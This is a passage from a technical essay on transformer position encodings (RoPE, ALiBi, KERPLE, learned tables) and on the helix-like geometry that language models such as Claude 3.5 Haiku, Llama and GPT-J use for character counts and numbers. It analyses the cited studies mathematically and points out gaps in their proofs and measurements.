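Jianlin Su and colleagues removed this difficulty in 2021 with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls the predominant method. RoPE rotates the queries and keys instead of adding anything to the token vectors. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair.

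Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Representational Position Encoding*, describe this in terms of groups. Let G(n) be the rotation for position n. Since every pair turns at a constant rate, G(m + n) = G(m)G(n), and the transpose of G(n) is G(−n). For a query q at position i and a key k at position j, the score is

(G(i)q)ᵀ(G(j)k) = qᵀG(j − i)k.

Moving both tokens by the same amount does not change their attention score. In a single plane that turns at rate θ, where q and k have lengths a and b and differ by an angle φ, the score is ab·cos(θ(j − i) + φ).

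RoPE also involves screw lines, but each token has its own. As j varies, the rotated key G(j)k traces a screw line on a sphere around the origin. The designer fixes its frequencies, and the token's content determines its radii, which are the lengths of k in each plane. If q and k are the same vector, with length 1 in every plane of a 128-dimensional head, the score is 64 at distance 0, about 43 at distance 10 and roughly 30 at distance 100. The score declines logarithmically, as in the sinusoidal code, but with a quarter as many circles. Other queries and keys give different curves, and the score can rise with distance.

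The matrix of rotary scores is generally not Toeplitz, because the tokens differ. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) separates content from position: RoPE multiplies the content part of the scores, entry by entry, by a Toeplitz kernel, whereas other relative methods add a Toeplitz matrix to the scores.

### The most general encodings of this kind

Suppose G(n) is any continuous family of rotations with G(m + n) = G(m)G(n). In finitely many dimensions, Stone's theorem implies that G rotates mutually perpendicular planes at constant rates and fixes any remaining directions. Every such encoding is therefore RoPE in some set of perpendicular axes, with some choice of frequencies.

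Zhang and colleagues write G(n) = exp(nL), where L is a skew-symmetric matrix, and prove that RoPE is the case in which L acts on separate pairs of coordinates. They also let L be a sum of terms acting on overlapping planes, and present this as a strict extension. But the sum is still a single skew-symmetric matrix, so the extension is strict only relative to RoPE with fixed axes and frequencies. Changing the axes adds little, because the learned query and key matrices can absorb any fixed rotation, so any substantial gain must come from changing the frequencies.

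Their experiments fit this interpretation. They trained models with 353 million and 770 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. In the smaller models, RoPE scored 51.73 and the version with rotations that do not depend on content scored 51.79. In the larger models, they scored 55.76 and 54.81, respectively.

Positions with several coordinates, such as the row and column of an image patch, need one skew-symmetric matrix per coordinate. These matrices must commute, because moving right and then down leads to the same place as moving down and then right. Liu and Zhou (2025) prove in *Rethinking RoPE* that the matrices must lie in a maximal abelian subalgebra, a largest possible set of skew-symmetric matrices that all commute. This set is unique up to a choice of perpendicular axes. Each plane then turns by an angle that is a linear function of the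 coordinates, and d dimensions allow at most d/2 independent coordinates.

If G(n) need not preserve lengths, it can take more forms. The entries of exp(tL) for a general matrix L are sums of terms tᵏe^{at} cos(ωt + φ). *PJ-RoPE* (2026) focuses on matrices that cannot be diagonalized, which produce terms such as t cos ωt. Zhang and colleagues use the simplest case, a matrix A with A² = 0, for which exp(nA) = I + nA. If we append a coordinate equal to 1 to each vector, exp(nA) can shift the vector by n times a fixed amount. The extra coordinate also lets a single matrix represent any rigid motion with a drift. When this method is applied to queries and keys, the score changes linearly with distance.

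### Linear, power and logarithmic penalties

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced Attention with Linear Biases, or ALiBi, which uses no position vectors. Instead, it subtracts a linear penalty, m(i − j), from token i's attention score for an earlier token j. Each head in an attention layer computes its own queries and keys and has its own fixed slope m. With eight heads, the slopes are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on down to 1/256.

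The linear penalty m|t| that ALiBi subtracts is the squared chord of the Wiener spiral enlarged by √m, so it is the square of a screw function. In KERPLE, Chi and colleagues generalize this to a class of penalties that all pass the Menger–Schoenberg test, so each is the square of a screw function. They tested two families of these penalties, in which each head learns positive parameters r₁ and r₂.

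| Penalty at distance t | Corresponding curve, up to scale |
|---|---|
| m·t (ALiBi) | Wiener spiral |
| r₁t^(r₂), with r₂ < 2 | fractional relative with H = r₂/2 |
| r₁t² | straight line |
| r₁ log(1 + r₂t) | logarithmic relative of the Wiener spiral |

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so apart from scaling, a penalty F² multiplies each weight by exp(−F²). This factor is the exponential kernel for ALiBi and the Gaussian kernel for the squared penalty. For the logarithmic penalty it is (1 + r₂t)^(−r₁), which falls off far more slowly. With slope 1/256, ALiBi reduces a token's weight to 2% of its unpenalized value at a distance of 1,000 positions. With slope ½, it does so at a distance of 8.

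Under a causal mask, ALiBi does not need the infinitely many dimensions of the Wiener spiral. For a query at position i, the penalty −m(i − j) equals mj minus the constant mi, and subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the softmax unchanged. ALiBi therefore has the same effect as adding mj to the score of each key j, which favours recent tokens. The spiral is needed only if tokens also attend forwards and the penalty has to be m|i − j|.

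Chi and colleagues also want the penalty to act as an inner product of position features. They state that c − F² is a positive definite kernel if the constant c is large enough, and that the value of c then does not affect the softmax output. Their lemma does not hold as stated, because a positive definite kernel with value c at t = 0 cannot fall below −c. F² can therefore be at most 2c, and no constant works for an unbounded F over all positions. For a text of n tokens, the penalty |t| requires c to be at least (n − 1)/2. This minimum grows with n because the n points on the Wiener spiral are corners of a cube in n − 1 dimensions, and the radius of the sphere through them increases with n.

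For F² = t², no constant c makes the matrix positive semidefinite, even with three tokens, because three points on a line do not lie on a sphere. Let M be the matrix with rows (c, c − 1, c − 4), (c − 1, c, c − 1) and (c − 4, c − 1, c), and let v = (1, −2, 1). Then vᵀMv = 0, so if M were positive semidefinite, Mv would be zero. But Mv = (−2, −2, −2) for every c. The proof wrongly assumes that vᵀMv cannot be zero when M is nonsingular. The method is unaffected, since c does not appear in the program and −F² has its geometric meaning without any constant.

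### Invariant scores on longer texts

Exact invariance does not ensure that a model can handle texts longer than those it trained on. Chi and colleagues trained models on 512-token stretches from each of several datasets and tested them on stretches of up to 16,384 tokens. The results below, for web pages, are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Method | 512 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
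|---|---|---|
| KERPLE, logarithmic | 23.9 | 21.4 |
| ALiBi | 23.9 | 22.5 |
| T5 (a learned bias for each range of distances) | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| RoPE | 24.2 | 269 |
| Sinusoidal | 33 | 30,046 |

Press and colleagues had found the same order earlier. Their sinusoidal model, trained on 512 tokens, improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady up to 50, and then got worse. RoPE improved with up to 200 extra tokens and T5 with up to 600.

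Invariance applies when two tokens move together, but a longer text also contains pairs of tokens further apart than any in training. On bounded screw lines, such as those of the sinusoidal code and RoPE, the scores for these new distances need not be low. A penalty that grows without bound keeps distant tokens from taking much of the weight. Chi and colleagues' tests of a Gaussian kernel support this explanation. When they added the kernel to the scores, the effect of distance was bounded, and perplexity on web text rose from 58 at the training length to over 10,000 on much longer texts. Perplexity stayed near 23 when they instead multiplied the content scores by a kernel exp(−r₁t^(r₂)) with a learned exponent r₂, so the result also depends on how the kernel is combined with the scores.

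### Learned tables of position vectors

Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) learn a separate vector for each position. Their design does not require the distance between two vectors to depend only on the distance between their positions, so any such invariance comes from training.

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, computed the Gram matrices of the position vectors in BERT and several of its successors. They found a Toeplitz pattern that was clearer in the newer and more accurate models. To measure this pattern, they replaced the entries on each diagonal with their average and computed R², the share of the variance in the matrix entries that the resulting Toeplitz matrix explains. They report R² only for ALBERT models, and only as points on a plot. R² was higher in the second version of ALBERT,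 which was trained for longer, and rose with benchmark scores.

These measurements use inner products, so they depend on the choice of origin. For many evenly spaced points on a straight line, R² is 0.73 when we measure the vectors from the middle of the line and 0.10 when we measure them from one end. A learned code with a drift could therefore look much less regular than it is. Applying the same formula to squared distances would avoid this problem.

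Wennberg and Henter also computed the part of the attention scores that depended on position, by replacing each word vector with the average over the vocabulary. In ALBERT's first layer this part was close to Toeplitz too, and in many heads it peaked at short distances. They then added a learned function of distance to the scores. The function was a sum of Gaussian bumps with adjustable centres, heights and widths. It needed only 2,160 extra parameters and improved ALBERT on seven of eight language tasks. Attention can use any function of j − i, so the learned function may differ between forward and backward distances and need not be minus a squared chord.

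In posts on the forum LessWrong in 2023, Adam Yedidia described GPT-2's table of position vectors as a helix. This shape comes from the leading principal components, so the full position vectors need not lie on a screw line.

### Averages over many texts

Researchers can also trace position through the deeper layers by averaging the activations at each position over many texts. Lu and Guo did this in a small Portuguese-to-English transformer that they trained with 128-dimensional vectors and the fixed sinusoidal code as its input. The first 80 input vectors formed an arch in the first two components, with the variance spread over many more. After the encoder, which reads the Portuguese, averages over 1,000 sentences formed a helix with three dominant components. A second helix appeared inside the decoder, which writes the English, but the decoder's final output was again an arch. Lu and Guo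 identified the helices from plots and did not measure whether distances or inner products were invariant.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) splits each activation in four larger models into an overall mean, a position mean, a mean for the text and a remainder. The means for 512 positions usually formed a smooth spiral. On web text, their estimated dimension, averaged over layers, was 11.4 in GPT-2, 12.5 in BERT, 10.2 in BLOOM and 9.4 in Llama 2.

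The variance is spread very unevenly over these dimensions. In GPT-2, the first component accounts for about half of it in most layers. In layers 1 to 11 of Llama 2, the first component accounts for at least 95% of the variance on web text.

If the distances in a position code depend only on how far apart the positions are, then 512 points in about a dozen dimensions are enough to determine its frequencies. Song and Zhong did not test whether the distances have this property. They showed that the Gram matrix of the position means, each scaled to unit length, varies smoothly from entry to entry, and proved that low-frequency cosines approximate any sufficiently smooth Gram matrix well. Their theorem does not assume that the matrix is Toeplitz, so smoothness alone can account for the sinusoids in GPT-2's position means.

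The smoothness depends on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, its position means were jagged, and the ten lowest frequencies explained about 50% of the Gram matrix's squared entries in the frequency domain, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. In BLOOM, which was trained on text and code, the spiral persisted even when the input was random tokens.

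BLOOM uses ALiBi and Llama 2 uses RoPE, so neither has position vectors, yet both have position means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the size of these means relative to the activations is 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2 on web text, compared with 0.84 in GPT-2. They probably come from the causal mask, because the token at position t can attend to exactly t tokens, so shifting the text changes that number. RoPE keeps attention scores unchanged when the text shifts if the queries and keys stay the same, but the queries and keys can still carry information about absolute position.

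### Does shift invariance force a torus, a helix or a line?

Lu and Guo argue that the relation between two words should stay the same when text is added before them, so the position part of the attention score should depend only on the distance between them. They conclude that the positions must lie on a torus of several dimensions, with the helix and the straight line as limiting cases, and that sines and cosines are therefore the natural choice.

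This is the list of finite-dimensional screw lines, and the conclusion is correct if distance is the invariant quantity. But Lu and Guo's condition concerns inner products, and for ordinary inner products it allows only the torus, possibly with a constant offset. A helix with a drift satisfies the condition only approximately, over a stretch short enough for an arc of a very large circle to approximate the straight drift.

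Attention imposes a weaker condition still, because W comes between the two position vectors. Take the parabola p(t) = (1, t, t²). Then

−(s − t)² = −s² + 2st − t²,

and each term on the right is a coordinate of p(s) times a coordinate of p(t). A fixed matrix W can therefore produce a score that depends exactly on s − t. But the parabola is not a screw line: its chord from t = 0 to 1 has length √2 ≈ 1.41, and the one from 1 to 2 has length √10 ≈ 3.16. Any invertible linear image of a circle can also give invariant scores, since W can undo the distortion. If W is symmetric and positive definite, the code has to be a linear image of a torus. Learned query and key matrices rarely meet this condition, because they usually differ.

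Training thus affects scores directly and distances only indirectly, so measurements of scores are especially relevant. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed pᵢᵀWpⱼ for the heads of GPT-2 Small and of five small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. For each head, they averaged the variance along the diagonals, which is zero for a Toeplitz matrix.

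In the algorithmic models, most heads had a variance close to zero. One head scored about 2 at even distances and about −1.5 at odd ones, which is a constant plus a component of frequency π. In GPT-2 Small, some heads were nearly constant, while others had variances of up to 142 and favoured both short distances and distances of around 300. The preference for short distances was invariant, but the one for distances around 300 was only roughly so in the middle of the range and not near the ends. After softmax over windows of 128 tokens, even the head with the largest variance attended to nearby tokens in much the same way wherever the window was, except at the very beginning.

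*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) also reports that GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same when sentences such as "The capital of France is" were shifted moderately in position, although GPT-2 tolerated shifts less well than models with RoPE did. A stable prediction is weak evidence about the position code, since many different scores can produce the same top token.

### The first and last positions

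Learned codes are least regular at the ends. The first position in GPT-2 is an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it a large share of their attention when no other position is relevant. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this to the position code. Queries in GPT-2 include a constant vector, the query bias. In layers 4 to 11, the key from position 1 points in nearly the same direction as this bias in most heads, while the keys from all other positions tend to point away from it. The code for position 1 therefore need not continue the curve that the other positions follow. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their measurements because it distorted the plots, so their spirals begin at the second position. They also excluded the last layer, where position means usually have little weight.

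Some position vectors get too little training. BERT was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, with sequences of 512 tokens used only in the last 10% of training. Wennberg and Henter found that in most BERT models the Toeplitz pattern is much clearer among the first 128 positions. In the BERT models that distinguish upper and lower case, the vectors for positions 385 to 512 appear almost untrained. RoBERTa and ELECTRA have a much stronger Toeplitz pattern than BERT.

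In a model with a causal mask, late positions also get less training as keys, even if every training text fills the whole window. In GPT-2's window, the number of queries that can use a position as a key falls from 1,024 at position 1 to one (its own) at position 1,024. Training therefore does very little to determine how the last few position vectors behave as keys.

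## Character counts and numbers in language models

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break every line before a fixed width, so a language model has to detect when a line is nearly full to predict such text. Its input contains only token numbers, without lengths, and its designers don't give it a code for the number of characters in a line. The model therefore has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last line break and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

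To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues removed the original breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### The count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For each character count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations over all tokens with that count. The first six principal components explain 95% of the variance among the 150 mean vectors. The vectors trace a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and form a more complicated twist in the next three. As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again, which is typical when many values are represented in few dimensions.

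Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses this subspace. In the first, the researchers deleted the leading components from the activations of one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. The second used a text wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line had reached 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. At the last two tokens, the researchers subtracted the mean vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. Swapping them within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break.

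Haiku builds the curve from the outputs of several attention heads. In the first layer, the output of each important head moves along an almost straight line as the count grows, and only the sum of the outputs curves. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Each head multiplies the number of tokens since the line break by a typical token length of about four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, can disturb the count. Some of the heads then attend to these characters as well as to the line break, and Haiku becomes less likely to end the line.

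### Rotating one count curve onto another

The line-break token carries a second curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. The heads' query and key matrices rotate the count curve so that count i lines up with width i + ε, where ε is a small offset. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is about ε characters short of the limit.

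A bounded screw line x suits the task of detecting when a character count i is ε short of the line width w. If its sphere is centred at the origin, a single rotation U maps x(i) to x(i + ε) for every i. The inner product of x(w) with Ux(i) is then K(w − i − ε), which is largest when w − i = ε, so the same matrix works for every line width. If counts and widths were represented in one dimension, the score would be a multiple of their product, which does not peak where they match.

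A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Their summed output spaces the numbers of remaining characters evenly along a curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. On real tokens, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

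Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model is asked for sentences of a given length, three heads in layer 18 count down to the end. They do the same for random strings and DNA sequences when the model has to infer the length from earlier examples. For random strings of 5 to 49 characters, the queries trace a curve of current positions and the keys a curve of target lengths. In two of the three heads, each position aligns best with a target length about equal to it, while the third matches early positions with longer lengths.

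### How close is the count curve to a screw line?

A continuous screw line that spans six dimensions has three frequencies and no drift. If the 150 mean vectors lay on such a line, three frequencies and three radii would determine all 11,175 distances between them. If only integer counts are considered, two circles, a drift and an alternation between odd and even counts would also span six dimensions, but the line-breaking task does not require such an alternation. The count curve may need more than six dimensions, since 5% of the variance lies outside the first six components.

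The curve is smoother than a Wiener spiral, which needs twelve components to capture 95% of its variance. The difference is modest because six components already capture 91% of the spiral's variance.

Averaging may also have smoothed the curve. Probes that estimate the count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 have a typical error of 5 characters. If all of this error comes from miscounting, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 5, then each mean vector averages a stretch of the curve, which multiplies the radius of a circle with frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). A circle with a period of 150 characters loses 2% of its radius, and one with a period of 25 loses 55%. After this averaging, even a Wiener spiral would have about 98% of its variance in six components. The measured 95% is therefore weak evidence that the underlying curve is smooth.

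Gurnee and colleagues also fitted the curve with Fourier components, which explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. But sums of sinusoids approximate many smooth curves well over a fixed window, including curves whose distances are not invariant.

Features and probes provide more direct evidence against invariance. Using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Probes for single counts also respond more broadly at higher counts. On a screw line, a rigid motion carries x(20) and its neighbours to x(120) and its neighbours, so similarity would fall off equally fast around both points. The widening suggests that neighbouring vectors are closer together at higher counts. If so, the distance between two vectors does not depend only on the difference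 between their counts.

Two other effects could contribute. The first is accumulated counting error. If each token adds an independent error to the count, the typical error grows like √n, and the average response of a feature would widen even if the underlying curve were a perfect screw line. The second is the mixture of line widths. Texts of 27 different widths contain lines that reach 20 characters, but only texts wrapped at 150 contain lines that reach 148. Some features respond to the line width as well as the count, so the mean vectors for high counts partly represent long lines. Using texts of a single width would remove this effect.

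### Counts on a logarithmic scale

A change of variable can turn some codes whose distances are not translation-invariant into screw lines. Suppose the distance between the vectors x(m) and x(n) depends only on the ratio m/n, so that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. Let y(u) = x(eᵘ). The distance from y(u) to y(v) then depends only on u − v, so the code is a screw line with log n as its parameter. The code moves around each of its circles at a constant rate in log n, so it completes a turn each time the count grows by a factor fixed for that circle.

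A purely logarithmic code would work badly for line breaking, which requires almost as much precision at the end of a long line as at the end of a short one. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 has length 0.69, but the step from 149 to 150 has length 0.0067, about a hundred times less. Milder changes of variable are possible. If the features near count n have a width proportional to w(n), the parameter s(n) = ∫ dn/w(n) makes all the widths equal.

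| Width of features | Parameter | Starting from 50, as far as from 10 to 20 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | n | 60 | 110 |
| proportional to √n | √n | 70.2 | 127.9 |
| proportional to n + 30 | log(n + 30) | 70 | 132.5 |
| proportional to n | log n | 100 | 200 |

The two middle rows are so close that only precise measurements could separate them.

One can test a candidate s by checking whether pairs of counts with the same |s(m) − s(n)| are equally far apart, up to noise. This assumes nothing about how distance grows with that difference. One can also avoid guessing s, because a screw line with finite speed has constant speed, so its parameter must be proportional to arc length. This would involve smoothing the mean vectors, measuring arc length along the resulting curve, and checking whether the lengths of the longer chords also depend only on the difference in arc length.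 Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor the later studies of open models described below ran such a test on character counts.

The boundary heads give indirect evidence about whether the code is logarithmic. On a logarithmic code, a rotation multiplies the count by a constant instead of adding to it. A head that responded most at 36 characters in a 40-character line would then respond most at 135 in a 150-character line, so the gap would grow from 4 characters to 15. Predicting line breaks requires a gap that does not depend on the width. Gurnee and colleagues report each head's offset as an average over widths, which could hide a gradual increase with width.

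### Open models and a period that matches the window

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the study on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Newline accuracy, the share of required line breaks that a model predicts, depended less on size than on model family. The GPT-2 models scored between 12% and 20%. Pythia-410m scored 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2-XL. Gemma-2-9B scored 78%. T-Tech attributes the differences between families to their training data.

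For four models, T-Tech also measured the angle of each mean vector in the plane of the first two principal components and fitted a straight line to the angle against the count. The slope of this line gives a period. The last row of the table shows the result of the same procedure for a Wiener spiral over 150 counts, using its exact principal components.

| Curve | Best layer | R² of linear probe for the count | Variance in three components | Fitted period | R² of period fit |
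|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | 154.7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 154.2 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 155.1 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 177.1 | 0.89 |
| Wiener spiral | – | – | 82.7% | 184 | 0.98 |

T-Tech notes that the stronger models' period of about 155 matches the line length. The curve makes about one turn over the window, as would either a circle with that period or the Wiener spiral. The spiral contains no isolated circle, but its first two components also turn steadily, with a fitted period only somewhat longer than the window. Repeating the fit on counts 1 to 75 would distinguish the two, because a circle's period would stay at 155 while the spiral's fitted period would fall to 92. T-Tech used only one line width, so a period set by the line would look the same as one set by the analysis.

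Haiku's character count is easiest to read very early, with a probe R² of 0.985 after layer 1, but none of the seven open models that T-Tech probed has its best layer among the first two. Haiku also needs six components to reach 95% of the variance, while Llama exceeds that with three. Three dimensions can hold one circle and a drift, so an ordinary helix is a natural first guess for Llama. Three components capture a smaller share of the variance for GPT-2's means than for the spiral, and the next three add only 3 percentage points. The rest of GPT-2's variance is spread over many directions, as noise would be.

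Todd and colleagues examined the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that three components explained 96.8% of the variance. Deleting these components greatly increased line-breaking errors. An ordinary helix fitted to the activations of individual tokens had an R² of 0.69. They then trained the model to bring its mean vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training it on its predictions. R² rose to 0.93, and the average error in line-break position fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

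Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6 characters, while R² rose only to 0.73, so the model may not need an exact screw line. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9 characters. Most of the benefit of training on the helix must therefore have come from changes elsewhere in the activations.

### How the count curve forms during training

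Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text of a fixed width. The count curve formed in an abrupt phase of training, when the model began to place line breaks accurately. Deleting the curve's subspace had no effect early in training, but it increasingly raised the loss and suppressed line-break predictions as the curve approached its final shape.

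Chaudhari interprets the transition as an escape from a saddle point, a point where the loss is flat but decreases in some direction. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one of them. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition.

The experiment shows that the curve and the skill develop together, but a single width gives little reason to expect translation-invariant distances, because the model only has to recognize when one particular limit is near. With many widths, the same comparison has to work at many places along the curve, which favours a code in which a fixed linear map shifts every count by the same amount. Even then, the code could be a linear image of a screw line rather than a screw line itself.

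### Numbers as a line and four periods

Written numbers differ from character counts because a token names the value. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums such as 37 + 25. They modelled the activation at the number a as

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)),

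with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by regression, assigns a vector to each of the nine functions. They call the result a generalized helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with a wrong first number, replacing the activation at that number with the helix fit for the right number, and measuring how much the score of the correct answer rises. The score rose by 8.34 with the true activation, 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with nine principal components, and 3.09 with a polynomial fit of the same size. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably misses part of how GPT-J represents numbers.

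Addition has a simple meaning on such a curve. Going from a to a + b turns the circle with period T by an angle of 2πb/T, which is the motion that slides a screw line along itself. The network has to compute the new angle from two separate activations, for instance through the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b fits the activations at the last token. In GPT-J, the multilayer perceptrons of layers 14 to 18, which process each token separately, build most of this helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines.

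GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this representation. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too small and 28% were exactly 10 too large. Numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the circle with the longest period separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions using the line alone gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

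### Which of the periods are real?

The period-2 sine is zero at every integer, so the nine functions span only eight dimensions there. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that its coefficients were negligible, and Todd and colleagues trained only the cosine for the same reason.

The evidence for period 2 is less clear than for 5 and 10. A Fourier transform of the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 shows a peak at period 2, but the peak disappears when 360 is included. A transform of 361 numbers has no frequency of exactly one half, so an alternation between odd and even numbers spreads over neighbouring frequencies. This does not fully explain why the peak disappears, because a steady alternation would keep 64% of its peak height. Interventions give better support. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to sharpen only the period-2 components of the two numbers in questions such as "What month is four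 months after June?". Accuracy rose from 36% to about 63%, and sharpening periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 together raised it to 73%.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 all describe the last digit. A general code for the last digit could also include periods of 10/3 and 5/2, and would then span nine dimensions. The three periods in the helix span five dimensions, which is enough to give each digit its own point but not to place all ten digits equally far apart.

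Period 100 is the least certain, because its circle makes exactly one turn over the range 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly for its large magnitude and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Over this range, sin(2πa/100) has a correlation of −0.78 with a, so regression cannot cleanly separate the circle from the linear term. Leaving out the linear term reduced the effect of the fit on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83.

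Later work has found similar periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes trained on addition in Llama reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model also uses these base-10 periods for intermediate sums of hours, months and weekdays, whose natural periods are 24, 12 and 7, and changing these components steers its answers. So Llama does not add months simply by rotating a circle of twelve, even if months lie on one, as the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds sinusoidal number codes in natural text across six models from three families. However, Fourier peaks alone do not show that a model's vectors cleanly encode remainders, because Fu and colleagues found such peaks in models whose vectors do not.

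### Does the helix fit establish a screw line?

The fit does not show that the points lie on a screw line, because C can be any matrix, so a linear image of a screw line would fit equally well. On a screw line, all the vectors in C would be perpendicular to one another, and the cosine and sine vectors for each period other than 2 would have the same length.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined some of these conditions in GPT-J. Most of the vectors were nearly perpendicular, but those for the period-100 sine and the line overlapped. Part of this overlap may come from the regression, because when two functions have a strong negative correlation, noise pushes their fitted vectors in similar directions. The vectors also generally get longer as the period increases. This is compatible with a screw line, whose circles can have different radii, but the cosine and sine vectors for each period must still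 be equal in length. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not discuss whether they are.

They also plotted the distances between the vectors for all pairs of numbers, which a direct test needs. The distances have a clear period of 10. Their average over starting points grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. But this average hides any variation among pairs with the same difference, such as 20 and 30 or 70 and 80. The pattern also breaks at 100, where the first principal component jumps. A single screw line cannot cover both two-digit and three-digit numbers if the vectors for 99 and 100 are much further apart than those for 98 and 99.

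### Logarithmic distances between written numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared differences with ratios as predictors of the distances between language models' representations of written numbers. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences and measured the distances between their average activations. In the best-fitting layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear function of |log m − log n| explained 83% to 88% of the variance in cosine distance, while a linear function of |m − n| explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic function also fit better in every tested layer from the middle of the network onward, in Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with both cosine and Euclidean distance.

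This is good evidence that distances are not translation-invariant over three orders of magnitude, but it does not establish a screw line in log n. On such a screw line, pairs with equal ratios are equally far apart, but distance need not be linear in |log m − log n|. The unexplained variance could come from pairs with equal ratios but unequal distances. The interpretation also depends on which distance is used. For vectors scaled to unit length, cosine distance is half the squared chord, so if it grew in proportion to |log m − log n|, the scaled vectors would follow an arc of a Wiener spiral with log n as its parameter. If Euclidean distance grew in that proportion, the vectors would lie on a straight line. These cases are hard to separate by correlation, because a straight-line fit to the spiral's chords has an R² of 0.95 for values evenly spaced in log n.

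Cacioli found no sign of periodic components beyond the logarithmic pattern, but the choice of numbers made them hard to detect. Above 10, every number in the set except 15 is a multiple of 10. All multiples of 10 fall on the same point of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so those circles add nothing to the distances between these numbers. The logarithmic result is therefore compatible with the circles of Kantamneni and Tegmark. A code could combine circles for the last digit with a logarithmic curve for size, in perpendicular directions. The combined curve would not be a screw line in n or in log n, although the circles would be one in n and the logarithmic curve would be one in log n.

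The role of the logarithmic pattern is also uncertain. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along a direction that tracks log n while the model compared quantities. In layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the shift had almost no effect.

One proposed explanation is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited capacity should give more resolution to common values. If values occur with frequency proportional to 1/n, making resolution proportional to frequency gives a logarithmic scale. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found frequencies proportional to about n^(−0.77). For these frequencies, the same rule gives the scale n^0.23, on which 100 and 1,000 are 2.8 times as far apart as 1 and 10. The fitted exponent in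 Llama and Mistral was about 0.01, which puts the two pairs almost equally far apart, so the models' codes are more compressed than this simple version of the theory predicts.

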